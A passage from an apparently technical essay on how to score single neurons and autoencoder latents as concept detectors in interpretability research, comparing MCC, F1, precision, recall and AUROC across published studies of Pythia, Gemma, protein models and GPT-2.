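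If only one neuron were tested, an MCC of 0.25 on 200 examples would look convincing, with a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of arising by luck. In a search over 4,096 neurons, one should expect the highest score to be about 0.25 even if none of them is related to the concept. The search can also miss a neuron that is related, since one with a true MCC of 0.20 would beat the highest-scoring unrelated neuron only about one time in five.

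The problem is worse for rare concepts, because chance scores then have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. Suppose 20 of the 200 texts have the concept and every neuron fires on 20 texts at random. The average neuron gets two hits, but the best of 4,096 will probably get seven or eight. That gives it an MCC of 0.28 or 0.33 and an F1 of 0.35 or 0.40, so using F1 doesn't avoid the problem. Neurons that seldom fire can also get a high MCC by chance. If all 4,096 fired on just three random texts each, three or four of them would fire only on texts with the concept, which gives an MCC of 0.37.

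Real neurons are not independent, which lowers the maximum chance score somewhat. Choosing a threshold for each neuron raises it, as does accepting strong negative correlations as well as positive ones. A researcher can measure the combined effect by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the texts and rerunning the whole search, including the choice of thresholds. The best score after each shuffle is one that this set of neurons reached by chance. More data also lowers the maximum, but slowly. Reducing it from 0.25 to 0.10 for 4,096 neurons takes about 1,300 examples.

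Scoring on held-out texts removes the inflation from the reported number, since luck with one set of labels doesn't carry over to another. A merely lucky neuron has an expected MCC of zero on 200 new texts, and its score would be above 0.14 or below −0.14 about 5 percent of the time.

A held-out score is fair only if the held-out texts play no part in choosing the neuron. If extracts from the same speech appeared in both sets, some of the luck would carry over. Some would also carry over if ten finalists were scored on the held-out texts and only the best score was reported. With 200 texts, the best of ten unrelated neurons would score about 0.11. Even a fair score doesn't show that the search chose the right neuron. If a lucky neuron displaced a better one in the first round, the held-out score will show that the first was lucky, but it won't recover the better one.

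## What studies of neurons in language models report

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for single neurons that matched each of more than 100 binary concepts. The models are small by current standards, but several later studies used the same method. The search also produced a clear example of a neuron with an excellent but misleading score.

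### More than 100 concepts in seven models

Some of the concepts are properties of a whole passage, such as the language of a text or the programming language of a source file. Others are properties of a single token, such as its part of speech, its capitalization or whether it is in the numerator of a fraction. Gurnee and colleagues also probed for compound words such as "social security" and for facts about people named in the text, such as their occupation.

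In each layer, they kept only the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then fitted a logistic regression with balanced class weights, so that it predicted the concept when the activation raised the concept's probability above its base rate, and scored it on held-out examples.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text or Go code. To test whether a model uses such a neuron, researchers fixed its activation at zero and measured the loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 percent. Neurons in the early layers more often responded to many unrelated word pairs. Some concepts had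 no good single neuron. For example, a probe for false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90 percent accuracy.

### Why MCC gave largely the same results

Gurnee and colleagues used F1 as their main score because the positive class matters more in a search for a concept's neuron. Someone looking for a French neuron wants to know how neurons respond to French text, and "not French" is hardly a concept in its own right. Gurnee and colleagues report in a footnote that MCC gave largely the same results, but they don't give the values.

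This is unsurprising given the composition of their probing sets. The table lists the average share of positives in each group of sets. The last column shows Lavazza and Morasca's limits for a neuron with an F1 of 0.83, about the average for the neurons the search selected.

| Concepts | Positives | Always-fire F1 | Possible MCC at F1 = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, programming languages, document sources | 11% | 0.20 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
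| Occupations | 17% | 0.29 | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| Grammar, compound words, types of athlete | 20% | 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| Capitalization and similar features, LaTeX elements | 26% | 0.41 | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Sex, living or dead, political party | 50% | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

In most of these sets, a high F1 almost determines the MCC, so ranking good neurons by MCC instead of F1 can hardly change their order. With 20 percent positives, any neuron with an F1 above 0.85 has a higher MCC than a neuron with an F1 of 0.83. The order of weaker neurons can change more. A neuron needs an F1 of about 0.68 to guarantee a higher MCC than one with an F1 of 0.57.

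The footnote is therefore good evidence that the two scores agree on strong neurons when positives are a minority. It provides little evidence about common concepts, since no collection averaged more than 50 percent positives. The French neuron's F1 of 0.92 and MCC of 0.52 could not have come from any set with the class balances in the table.

The same footnote's description of MCC as "a balanced accuracy metric" is inaccurate. Balanced accuracy depends only on recall and specificity, while MCC also changes with the share of positives. The phrase may only mean that MCC takes both classes into account, but a reader who took it literally would wrongly expect an MCC from a probing set to carry over to ordinary text.

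### How good is an average F1 of 0.83?

Gurnee and colleagues compared five ways of selecting a neuron, from a simple difference in average activation to an optimization method that took about 180 times as long. All five methods had an average F1 between 0.818 and 0.832, and the simple difference did as well as any. As a control, they scored randomly chosen neurons, which averaged 0.573.

A detector that always fires would average an F1 of about 0.33 when each collection of concepts is weighted by its size, so 0.33 is a better baseline than zero. The random neurons, at 0.573, are well above this baseline, and the selected neurons, at 0.832, are about three quarters of the way from it to a perfect score. On a set with 20 percent positives, an F1 of 0.573 corresponds to an MCC between 0.45 and 0.59, and an F1 of 0.832 to one between 0.79 and 0.82.

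Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even random neurons contain a lot of information about these concepts. That is probably true, but two choices in their procedure raised the figure. They filtered the neurons first in all their experiments, so the random neurons were apparently drawn from the 1,024 in each layer that differed most between positives and negatives. That is half of the 2,048 neurons in a layer of the smallest model, but only one in sixteen in the largest. They also reported the best layer for each combination of model and concept, which means the best of six random neurons in the smallest model and the best of 32 in some of the larger ones. A neuron drawn at random from the whole model would score lower. Taking the best layer also raises the 0.83 somewhat, because they chose the layer using the same held-out examples they used to compute the score.

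### The paper-title neuron

One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of tokens in the titles of scientific papers, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted the tokens that activated it, fewer than half were in paper titles. The others were in section titles, so the neuron responded to something broader than the concept they had probed for.

The high F1 was possible because most tokens in a scientific paper are neither in its title nor in a section title. If the negatives are a random sample of non-title tokens, very few of them are in section titles, so there are few chances for a false positive. But the positives are far more common in the probing set than in the papers.

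The effect is easy to reproduce with invented rates. Suppose the neuron fires on 95 percent of tokens in paper titles (r = 0.95) and 1 percent of all other tokens (f = 0.01).

| Share of tokens in paper titles | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

With 20 percent positives, the neuron looks nearly perfect on both Matthews correlation and F1. A ten-token paper title makes up about 1 percent of a 1,024-token excerpt. At that share, slightly more than half of the neuron's firings are false alarms, much as in the real case. Across a larger body of text where one token in a thousand belongs to a paper title, more than nine in ten firings would be false alarms.

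On the probing set, this neuron's MCC is 0.94, practically the same as its F1, so reporting MCC would not have revealed the problem. Both scores are computed from the same unrepresentative counts. MCC also includes true negatives, but these come from a sample with hardly any section titles. At realistic shares of titles, both scores are much lower, and F1 falls further than MCC.

Different negatives would have exposed the problem under either score. Suppose half of the negatives came from section titles, and the neuron fired on 95 percent of those and on none of the other negatives. The false positive rate would then be 0.475, and with 20 percent positives the F1 would be 0.49 and the MCC 0.38. Gurnee and colleagues built some of their other datasets this way. For numerators, half of the negatives were tokens in denominators and the other half were random tokens. But doing the same for paper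 titles requires suspecting in advance that the neuron might also fire on section titles.

They illustrate the general difficulty with a neuron for politicians. If every example is a person's name, a neuron that responds to all political content looks like a politician neuron, because the set contains no other political content. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person looks like one too, because few random tokens refer to people. A set with both kinds of negative can rule out both explanations, but not others that nobody has thought of.

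### Estimating precision in real text

Holzmann and Klar's formula for precision at a new prevalence needs recall and the false positive rate. If a study reports only precision and the share of positives in its probing set, the same formula written in odds gives the precision in real text. Write P for the precision in the probing set, π for the share of positives there, and P′ and π′ for the same quantities in real text. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, then

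P′/(1 − P′) = P/(1 − P) · [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

When the paper-title neuron fires in the probing set, the odds that it is correct are 0.19 to 0.008, or about 24 to 1. Lowering the share of positives from 20 percent to 0.1 percent divides the odds of a positive by 250, so the odds of a correct firing fall to about 0.095 to 1, which is a precision of 0.09.

The precision estimate depends on the false positive rate, f, and a small probing set measures a low rate poorly. If the neuron fired on 10 of 1,000 negatives, the 95 percent confidence interval for f would be about 0.005 to 0.018. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent and a recall of 0.95, the precision could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.16. A neuron that fired on none of the 1,000 negatives could still have a false positive rate of 0.003, which would give a precision of 0.24. For a concept this rare, a perfect score on a probing set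 of ordinary size doesn't show that most of the neuron's firings are correct.

When a set includes negatives that the researcher chose for their difficulty, the overall false positive rate no longer applies to real text. It is then better to measure the rate for each kind of negative and weight it by how common that kind is:

f′ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose section titles make up 1 percent of all non-title tokens, and the neuron fires on 95 percent of them and on 0.05 percent of the other non-title tokens. The weighted rate is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.0005, or about 0.01, as in the table. The separate rates also show that nearly all false alarms come from section titles, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

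A more direct way to measure precision is to run the model on real text, draw a random sample of the neuron's firings and label them by hand. With 200 firings, half of them right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points however rare the concept is. This works because precision depends only on the firings, which are easy to collect. Recall in real text is harder to measure, since one has to find enough examples of the concept without using the neuron.

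### The German-context neuron

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed neuron 669 in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model through training. This neuron activates on German text. They collected 10,000 of its activation values on German text and 10,000 on English text, both from Europarl. They fitted a logistic regression on 16,000 of these values and computed F1 on the other 4,000.

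The neuron's F1 reached 0.9 early in training, by the thirteenth checkpoint (saved version of the model), and 0.97 by the thirtieth. In a footnote, Quirke and colleagues cite Chicco and Jurman's case for MCC and report that MCC gave similar results, but they print only the F1 scores, as the earlier study did.

On a balanced set, a neuron that always fires has an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.97 is still excellent but closer to an uninformative score than it would be for a rare concept. With half of the examples in German, an F1 of 0.97 implies an MCC of 0.94, so the footnote must be right about this neuron. The two scores differ more for weaker neurons. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training, and at an F1 of 0.85 the MCC can range from 0.68 to 0.77.

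Chance can't explain such values, even though the search covered 12,288 neurons at many checkpoints. On 4,000 test values, an unrelated neuron's MCC has a standard error of 0.016, so the highest MCC among a million unrelated neurons would be below 0.1.

The 0.97 is limited evidence that the neuron is specific to German, because all the negatives were English and a neuron that fired on any language except English would have scored just as well. Gurnee and colleagues used a much harder test, with eight other languages among their negatives, including Dutch and Swedish. Quirke and colleagues have other evidence linking the neuron to German, since it directly raises the model's output scores for common German words and hardly changes those for common English ones.

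A firing would also be less reliable in ordinary text than the balanced set suggests. Suppose the neuron makes errors equally often in both languages, so that r = 0.97 and f = 0.03. In a corpus with 1 percent German, only a quarter of its firings would be on German text, and it would have an F1 of 0.39 and an MCC of 0.48. These figures assume that the false positive rate on English also applies to the rest of the non-German text, which nobody has tested.

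Neither F1 nor Matthews correlation measures how much the rest of the model relies on a neuron. Quirke and colleagues found that a neuron distinguished German from English text long before the rest of the model relied on it. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average on English text and measured the increase in the model's loss on German text. At checkpoint 20, when the F1 was already above 0.9, the loss rose by only 0.4 percent. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10 percent.

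Most of the other 228 neurons never had a noticeable effect on the loss, and many stopped distinguishing the languages soon after they started. A high F1 or MCC shows that a neuron's activation is associated with German text, but only an intervention such as this one can show whether the model uses the neuron.

### F1, precision and recall for autoencoder latents

Much of the field has since moved from neurons to the units of sparse autoencoders, called latents. Choosing a threshold for scoring is easier with a latent than with a neuron, because a latent is exactly zero on most tokens, which makes zero the natural choice.

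Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether latents detect the first letter of a word. They chose this concept because the correct label is always clear. For each of the 26 letters, they trained an ordinary linear probe on all the activations in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, then took the latent whose direction was most similar to the probe's. The probe had a higher F1 than the latents in every autoencoder they tested.

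One autoencoder latent appeared to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short" in all its spellings, fired on that word and also supplied the information about its first letter. Chanin and colleagues, who call this absorption, confirmed it by removing the part of the second latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, after which the latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the letter. Absorption occurs because training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents at a time, which favors one latent that covers both facts about "short" over two separate ones.

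This latent misses particular words every time. Its F1 of 0.81 does not show that pattern and suggests a good but slightly noisy detector. MCC would add nothing here, because for a letter that starts at most a tenth of all words, an F1 of 0.81 means an MCC between 0.79 and 0.83.

Chanin and colleagues plotted precision and recall, which were more informative. Autoencoders that use few latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those that use many tended to have the reverse. For concepts this rare, neither F1 nor MCC distinguishes the two patterns, although a high-precision latent can be trusted when it fires and a high-recall latent when it doesn't.

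Gurnee and colleagues had used precision and recall in the same way for neurons. In the largest Pythia model, the neuron they found for passive verbs had high recall but low precision. This led them to check what else it fired on, and they found neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. A neuron they found for verbs in general had high precision but low recall, so they checked which verbs it missed. It did not fire on passive verbs and several other kinds.

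### AUROC in protein models

Two studies from 2026 score neurons by AUROC. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examines how two language models trained on protein sequences recognise a segment that occurs twice in the same protein. Each token in these sequences is one of 20 amino acids. The study identified about 3,400 neurons that matter for this task in one model and 3,500 in the other, then compared each neuron with a list of binary concepts. These included each individual amino acid, groups of amino acids with similar chemistry, and membership in a repeated segment. The study labelled each neuron with the concept that had the highest AUROC.

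AUROC is clearly better for comparing detectors of common and rare concepts because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is. A single amino acid might make up 5 percent of tokens and a large chemical group 40 percent. A neuron with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would have an F1 of 0.47 and an MCC of 0.50 on the amino acid, but an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.79 on the group. Either score would therefore make detectors of large groups look better than equally accurate detectors of single amino acids.

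AUROC can favour concepts that are too narrow. Suppose an idealized neuron fires equally strongly on two similar amino acids, isoleucine and valine, and on nothing else, and that each of the two makes up 5 percent of tokens. If the list of concepts has none for exactly this pair, the neuron must get a less fitting label.

| Candidate concept | Precision | Recall | AUROC | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
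| Isoleucine only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Isoleucine, valine and leucine | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Isoleucine has the highest AUROC, although half of the firings are on something else. The false alarms barely affect the AUROC because valine is only a small part of all the tokens that are not isoleucine. F1 and MCC are both highest for the group of three. Pomerants and colleagues found that neurons matched single amino acids most often, followed by groups that tend to replace each other in evolution. The choice of AUROC may partly explain why single amino acids came first, but the effect should be limited because their list includes many groups, and a group that fits exactly gets an AUROC of 1.

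### High AUROC for concepts that a neuron does not represent

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate one MLP layer while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. Researchers use transcoders because they expect features to be easier to interpret than neurons.

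Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled in 2025 to test probes built on sparse autoencoders. The tasks cover sentiment, factual recall, programming code, toxicity and other concepts. Both studies scored probes by AUROC. Probes using a single neuron averaged between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the model, and those using a single transcoder feature averaged between 0.79 and 0.85. Neurons scored higher in every comparison. Each figure comes from the layer with the best test score, which raises both sets of scores somewhat but is unlikely to have changed which was higher.

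The transcoders did better at detecting pairs of words, or bigrams, such as "public health". Gurnee and colleagues had already tested neurons on compound words, using 2,000 sequences that ended in a given pair and 8,000 that contained only one of the two words in the pair's place. Many neurons separated the two kinds almost perfectly. In a wider body of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

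Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test on 1,500 bigrams in newer models. In each set, half of the examples contained the bigram, a quarter lacked its first word and a quarter lacked its second. For each bigram, they then looked at the example from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, that most activated the unit the probe had chosen.

| Model and unit | Mean AUROC by layer, one unit | Strongest example contains the bigram |
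|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.96 to 0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.98 to 0.99 | 21.7% |

The neurons in Qwen 3 4B have an average AUROC of about 0.95, but the text that most strongly activates the chosen neuron contains the bigram for only about nine of the 1,500 bigrams. Two transcoders for the same model had similar AUROCs, but the features of the first passed this check for 21.7 percent of bigrams and those of the second for only 2.6 percent. AUROC therefore gave almost no indication of which transcoder had real bigram features.

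The cause is the same as for the paper-title neuron. Every negative contains one of the two words, so the set tests whether the neuron can tell "public health" from "public school", but not how it responds to unrelated text. The bigrams are also rare. Shabalin and Piotrowski required at least 3,000 occurrences in a billion tokens, or three per million. At that rate, a neuron that caught 95 percent of the occurrences and fired on only one in 10,000 other tokens would have a precision below 3 percent. F1 and MCC on the balanced set would not have shown this, and neither did the AUROC.

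The check uses only one example per neuron, so it could miss a neuron that responds reliably to a bigram but even more strongly to something else. Such a neuron would be a poor bigram detector, but its activity would still be related to the bigram.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how far the meaning of a unit depends on the strength of its activation. They showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The same neuron can therefore seem to detect a single concept at a high firing threshold and a mixture of several at a low one. A score taken only at the best threshold, or averaged over all thresholds as AUROC is, hides this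 difference.

### Measuring the response without a yes or no

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no prediction with a measure of how strongly each neuron responds to a concept, in units of that neuron's ordinary variation. Wilam applied the method to Python constructs, such as the for loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code.

The method needs three sets of generated programs. Set A contains the construct. Set B contains the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment or a string. Set C is ordinary code, which supplies the standard deviation σ₀ of each neuron's activation at a comparable position. A neuron's value for the construct is then

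(average activation on A − average activation on B) / σ₀

up to a refinement that takes the kind of position into account for each program. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the mere word. The generator draws variable names, nesting, length and surrounding statements at the rates found in a large collection of real Python files. Wilam draws the whole collection of programs twice, and the difference between the two results shows how much of a value is noise.

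One argument for this method is that ordinary probes stop being informative. Wilam trained linear probes on whole layers to separate set A from set B, and their median accuracy was 0.998 at the first checkpoint after training began and 0.999 at the end. AUROC was no better at showing differences between constructs or changes during training. The argument is weaker for single neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski's one-neuron probes averaged below 0.9, which left plenty of room for scores to differ.

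The proposed measure has no threshold and doesn't depend on how many examples of the concept are in the set. The simulated neuron from the discussion of thresholds, whose activation is two standard deviations higher on texts with the concept, would score about 2 on this measure at every prevalence, whereas its best F1 ranged from 0.96 to 0.32 as prevalence changed.

The results still depend on the choice of examples. When Wilam changed the proportions of surrounding features, such as nesting and nearby statements, the results changed by a median of 2.3 times the difference between two random draws. For eight constructs, sets A and B also differed in which other statements they contained, so part of the measured response may be to those statements. Wilam reports the composition of the set, which lets readers see such problems but doesn't remove them.

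The 5 percent of neurons with the largest values seem to affect the model's predictions. Wilam set them to zero for each of 16 constructs and measured the loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of the main phase of training, this raised the loss more than zeroing random sets of the same size in 14 of the 16 cases. The test zeroed about 7,400 neurons at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them is important.

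A single average also doesn't show how evenly a neuron responds. The simulated neuron responds by two standard deviations to every text with the concept. A neuron that responds by four to half of those texts and not at all to the rest has the same average. At a prevalence of 0.1, the two neurons' best F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.61 and 0.62, while their best MCCs are 0.57 and 0.63. At the thresholds with the best F1, the first neuron has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.62, and the second has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.47. The second neuron probably represents only part of the concept, and the gap between its precision and recall is the clearest sign of this.

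## Tests on neurons whose concept is known

A high F1 or MCC doesn't prove that a concept is the right one for a neuron, and for most neurons nobody knows the right concept. Scores are easier to compare on units whose concept is known in advance. An image classifier, for example, has one output unit per class, and training makes each unit respond to its own class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses such units to compare 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies of neurons. Its framework, NeuronEval, treats every score as a function of two lists, the neuron's activation on each example and a label for whether the example has the concept.

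### Two framings that swap precision and recall

One can use the neuron to predict the concept, as in the French example, or use the concept to predict when the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues call these framings classification and simulation, and use simulation by default. Switching between them swaps false positives with false negatives, so precision and recall also swap. The French neuron has a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.95 under classification, and 0.95 and 0.88 under simulation. Its F1 of 0.92 and MCC of 0.52 stay the same, because swapping false positives with false negatives doesn't change the result of either formula.

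AUROC, average precision and balanced accuracy do change. NeuronEval calls the usual AUROC, where the activation ranks the examples, "inverse AUC". All names below follow the classification framing, so precision is always the share of a neuron's firings where the concept is present.

A small example shows why neither precision nor recall is enough. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires only on the three pets. The neuron has perfect precision for "animal", which is too broad a concept, and perfect recall for "dog", which is too narrow. F1 is 0.67 for "animal", 0.80 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". MCC is 0.71 for "dog" and 1 for "pet", but it is undefined (0/0) for "animal" because every picture has that label.

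In many studies, human raters see the examples that activate a neuron most and judge whether the explanation fits. This measures only precision, so for a neuron that responds only to pets, the raters would approve of "animal" as readily as "pet".

### Deleting and doubling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The Missing Labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds labels to random other examples until the number of labels has about doubled, which imitates a concept that is too broad. If the original concept was right, a useful score should fall in both tests.

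They first rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version of the tests. How far it fell beyond 0.001 didn't matter.

They ran the tests in eight settings, six with vision models and two with language models:

- output units of classifiers trained on ImageNet (objects) and Places365 (scenes)
- hidden units of two such classifiers
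- units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing color, in the CUB200 pictures, either inside a model or as linear probes on top of one
- output units of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens, tested on 204,800 tokens of web text

The figures are the average share of neurons whose score fell.

| Score | Name in NeuronEval | Missing Labels | Extra Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
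| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUROC, roles swapped | AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |

Correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the simulation version of average precision all passed. Precision can't fall when labels are added, because extra labels can turn false positives into true positives but not the reverse. Recall stays about the same when labels are removed at random, because the neuron still fires on about the same share of the remaining labeled examples.

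The other failures come mostly from imbalance. If a neuron matches its concept exactly and the concept has frequency γ, deleting half the concept's positive labels lowers accuracy by γ/2. For a concept found in one example in 1,000, the drop is 0.0005, too small to count as a fall. AUROC falls by even less, because the deleted examples become false positives among a huge number of negatives. On the bird features, each present in at least 5 percent of pictures, AUROC fell for every neuron in both tests.

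Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with real categories from WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related, because real concepts that are too broad or too narrow don't differ from the right one at random. They replaced each class with the smallest category that contains it, and each category with its largest subclass. With the broader replacement, F1 still fell for 99.8 percent of neurons and correlation for 99.6 percent. With the narrower one, F1 fell for 91.8 percent and correlation for 100 percent.

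The hidden units are weaker evidence, because their concepts weren't known in advance. For each unit, the experimenters took the label with the highest IoU when the unit fired on its top 0.5 percent of examples. Since F1 and IoU rank concepts in the same order, this choice may have helped F1 in those settings.

### What happens to MCC

In these experiments, "correlation" means the Pearson correlation between the labels and the neuron's raw activation. MCC, which requires a firing threshold, was not among the 18 scores, but its result is easy to derive.

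Deleting half the labels at random halves the covariance between firing and concept. The standard deviation of the labels changes from √(γ(1 − γ)) to √((γ/2)(1 − γ/2)). Dividing the new MCC by the old one gives

½ · √(γ(1 − γ)) / √((γ/2)(1 − γ/2)) = √((1 − γ)/(2 − γ))

In the Extra Labels test, an example without the concept gets a label with probability γ/(1 − γ). This shrinks the covariance by a factor of 1 − γ/(1 − γ), or (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ), and the standard deviation of the labels becomes √(2γ(1 − 2γ)). The ratio of new to old MCC is then

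√((1 − 2γ)/(2(1 − γ)))

A neuron that matches its concept exactly starts with an MCC of 1, so these ratios are its new scores. Its F1 falls to 2/3 in each test, because either precision or recall drops to one half while the other stays at 1.

| Concept frequency γ | MCC, missing labels | MCC, extra labels | F1, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
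| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues also simulated neurons that match their concept exactly. These neurons are either on or off, so "correlation" in the simulation is MCC. The results agree with the formulas. For example, at γ = 0.499, the rescaled score falls by 0.478 with extra labels, which corresponds to an MCC of 0.04.

For rare concepts, F1 and MCC respond almost equally to labels that are too broad or too narrow. They differ in the top row, where doubling the labels produces a concept that is present in 99.8 percent of examples, while the neuron still fires on about half of them. The MCC of 0.04 correctly indicates that the neuron's firing then has almost nothing to do with the label. F1 is 0.67, the same as for a neuron that fires at random just as often. F1 passes the test because it fell from 1, but a researcher who saw only the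 0.67 couldn't tell the two neurons apart.

The tests' threshold of 0.001 is arbitrary, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which the score must fall by at least some fixed amount at every concept frequency, however low. They show that F1 meets this definition, with a fall of one third. MCC also meets it, because the formulas above give a fall of at least 0.29 at every frequency. Accuracy fails because its fall shrinks to zero as γ does.

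The two ratios for MCC also hold for neurons that match their concept imperfectly, because the derivation never uses the match. The ratio for F1 depends on how often the neuron fires. With a firing rate of q, deleting half the labels multiplies F1 by about

(γ + q)/(γ + 2q)

which is close to 1 if the neuron fires much less often than its concept occurs.

This probably explains the weakest result for F1, which fell for only 57 percent of the output units of the Places365 classifier, compared with at least 95 percent of neurons in each of the other seven settings. Suppose that 100 pictures have the concept and the neuron fires on just four of them and on nothing else. F1 is 0.077, and deleting half the labels lowers it to about 0.074 on average. If three of the four hits keep their labels, though, F1 rises to 0.11. MCC falls more clearly on average, from 0.20 to 0.14, but it also rises slightly,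 to 0.21, when three hits keep their labels. Correlation with the raw activation doesn't rely on just four pictures, and it fell for 99 percent of the units.

### Ranking correct pairs above wrong ones

F1 and correlation pass both tests, but the tests are easy to pass, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran a harder comparison. They scored every neuron in a layer against every concept on a list, sorted all the neuron-concept pairs by score, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one and close to 0 for random scores.

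Correlation came first, with an average of 0.877 and an average rank of 1.6 among 17 scores (F1 and IoU share a place). F1 averaged 0.814, with an average rank of 6.7. The simulation version of average precision averaged 0.841, with an average rank of 3.9. The usual average precision, which ranks the examples by activation, averaged only 0.690, with an average rank of 9.3.

The paper gives the number of settings as eight in one place and ten in another. Ten is correct, since the appendix lists ten and the published averages match the means of all ten. The settings are not all independent, because four use the same ImageNet classifier, with or without broader categories and with either true labels or labels guessed by another model.

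| Setting | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet with broader categories, true labels | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Bird features, units inside a model | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Bird features, linear probes | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average of all ten settings | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The two bird settings account for 70 percent of the total gap between correlation and F1. The gap is much smaller for GPT-2, where the concepts are tokens.

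Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the lead of scores based on raw activations to the information lost in thresholding and to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every neuron. Within a setting, all neurons had to fire on the same top share of examples, which caps both F1 and MCC for concepts much more common than this share. The gap should therefore not be read as evidence that MCC is the better score.

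In the first row of the table, MCC and F1 must give the same result if the neurons fire equally often. Every ImageNet class is equally common, so both scores then depend only on the number of hits and rank the pairs in the same order. The small advantage of correlation there (0.9998 to 0.9989) must come from using the raw activation.

Where concepts differ in frequency, the closest available substitute for MCC is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its simulation version, which Oikarinen and colleagues tried in an appendix. These two measures are rescaled forms of informedness and markedness, whose geometric mean is MCC. On ImageNet with broader categories, this score reached 0.889, compared with 0.876 for F1 and 0.940 for correlation. With guessed labels, all three were within 0.005 of each other. MCC would therefore probably do slightly better than F1 here, but it would lose most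 of correlation's advantage because it requires thresholded activations.

Output units may also be unlike the neurons that researchers usually want to understand. In GPT-2, each output unit gives the probability that a certain token comes next. Training forces an output unit to match one class, but nothing forces a neuron in a middle layer to match any concept on a list. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same caveat and are more confident in the label tests, whose results follow from the formulas, than in the ranking.

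### Samples drawn from the strongest activations

A score that passes every test can still mislead if the examples are badly chosen. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Labelling every text would have cost too much, so half of each neuron's test examples came from its strongest activations and half were random.

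Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 examples from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation then fell for only 60 percent of neurons in the Extra Labels test, compared with 99.9 percent before, and its average in the ranking test dropped from 0.877 to 0.661.

The strongest activations already have the concept, so an extra label can only show up among the 25 random examples. Each has a chance γ of carrying one, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is

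1 − (1 − γ)²⁵

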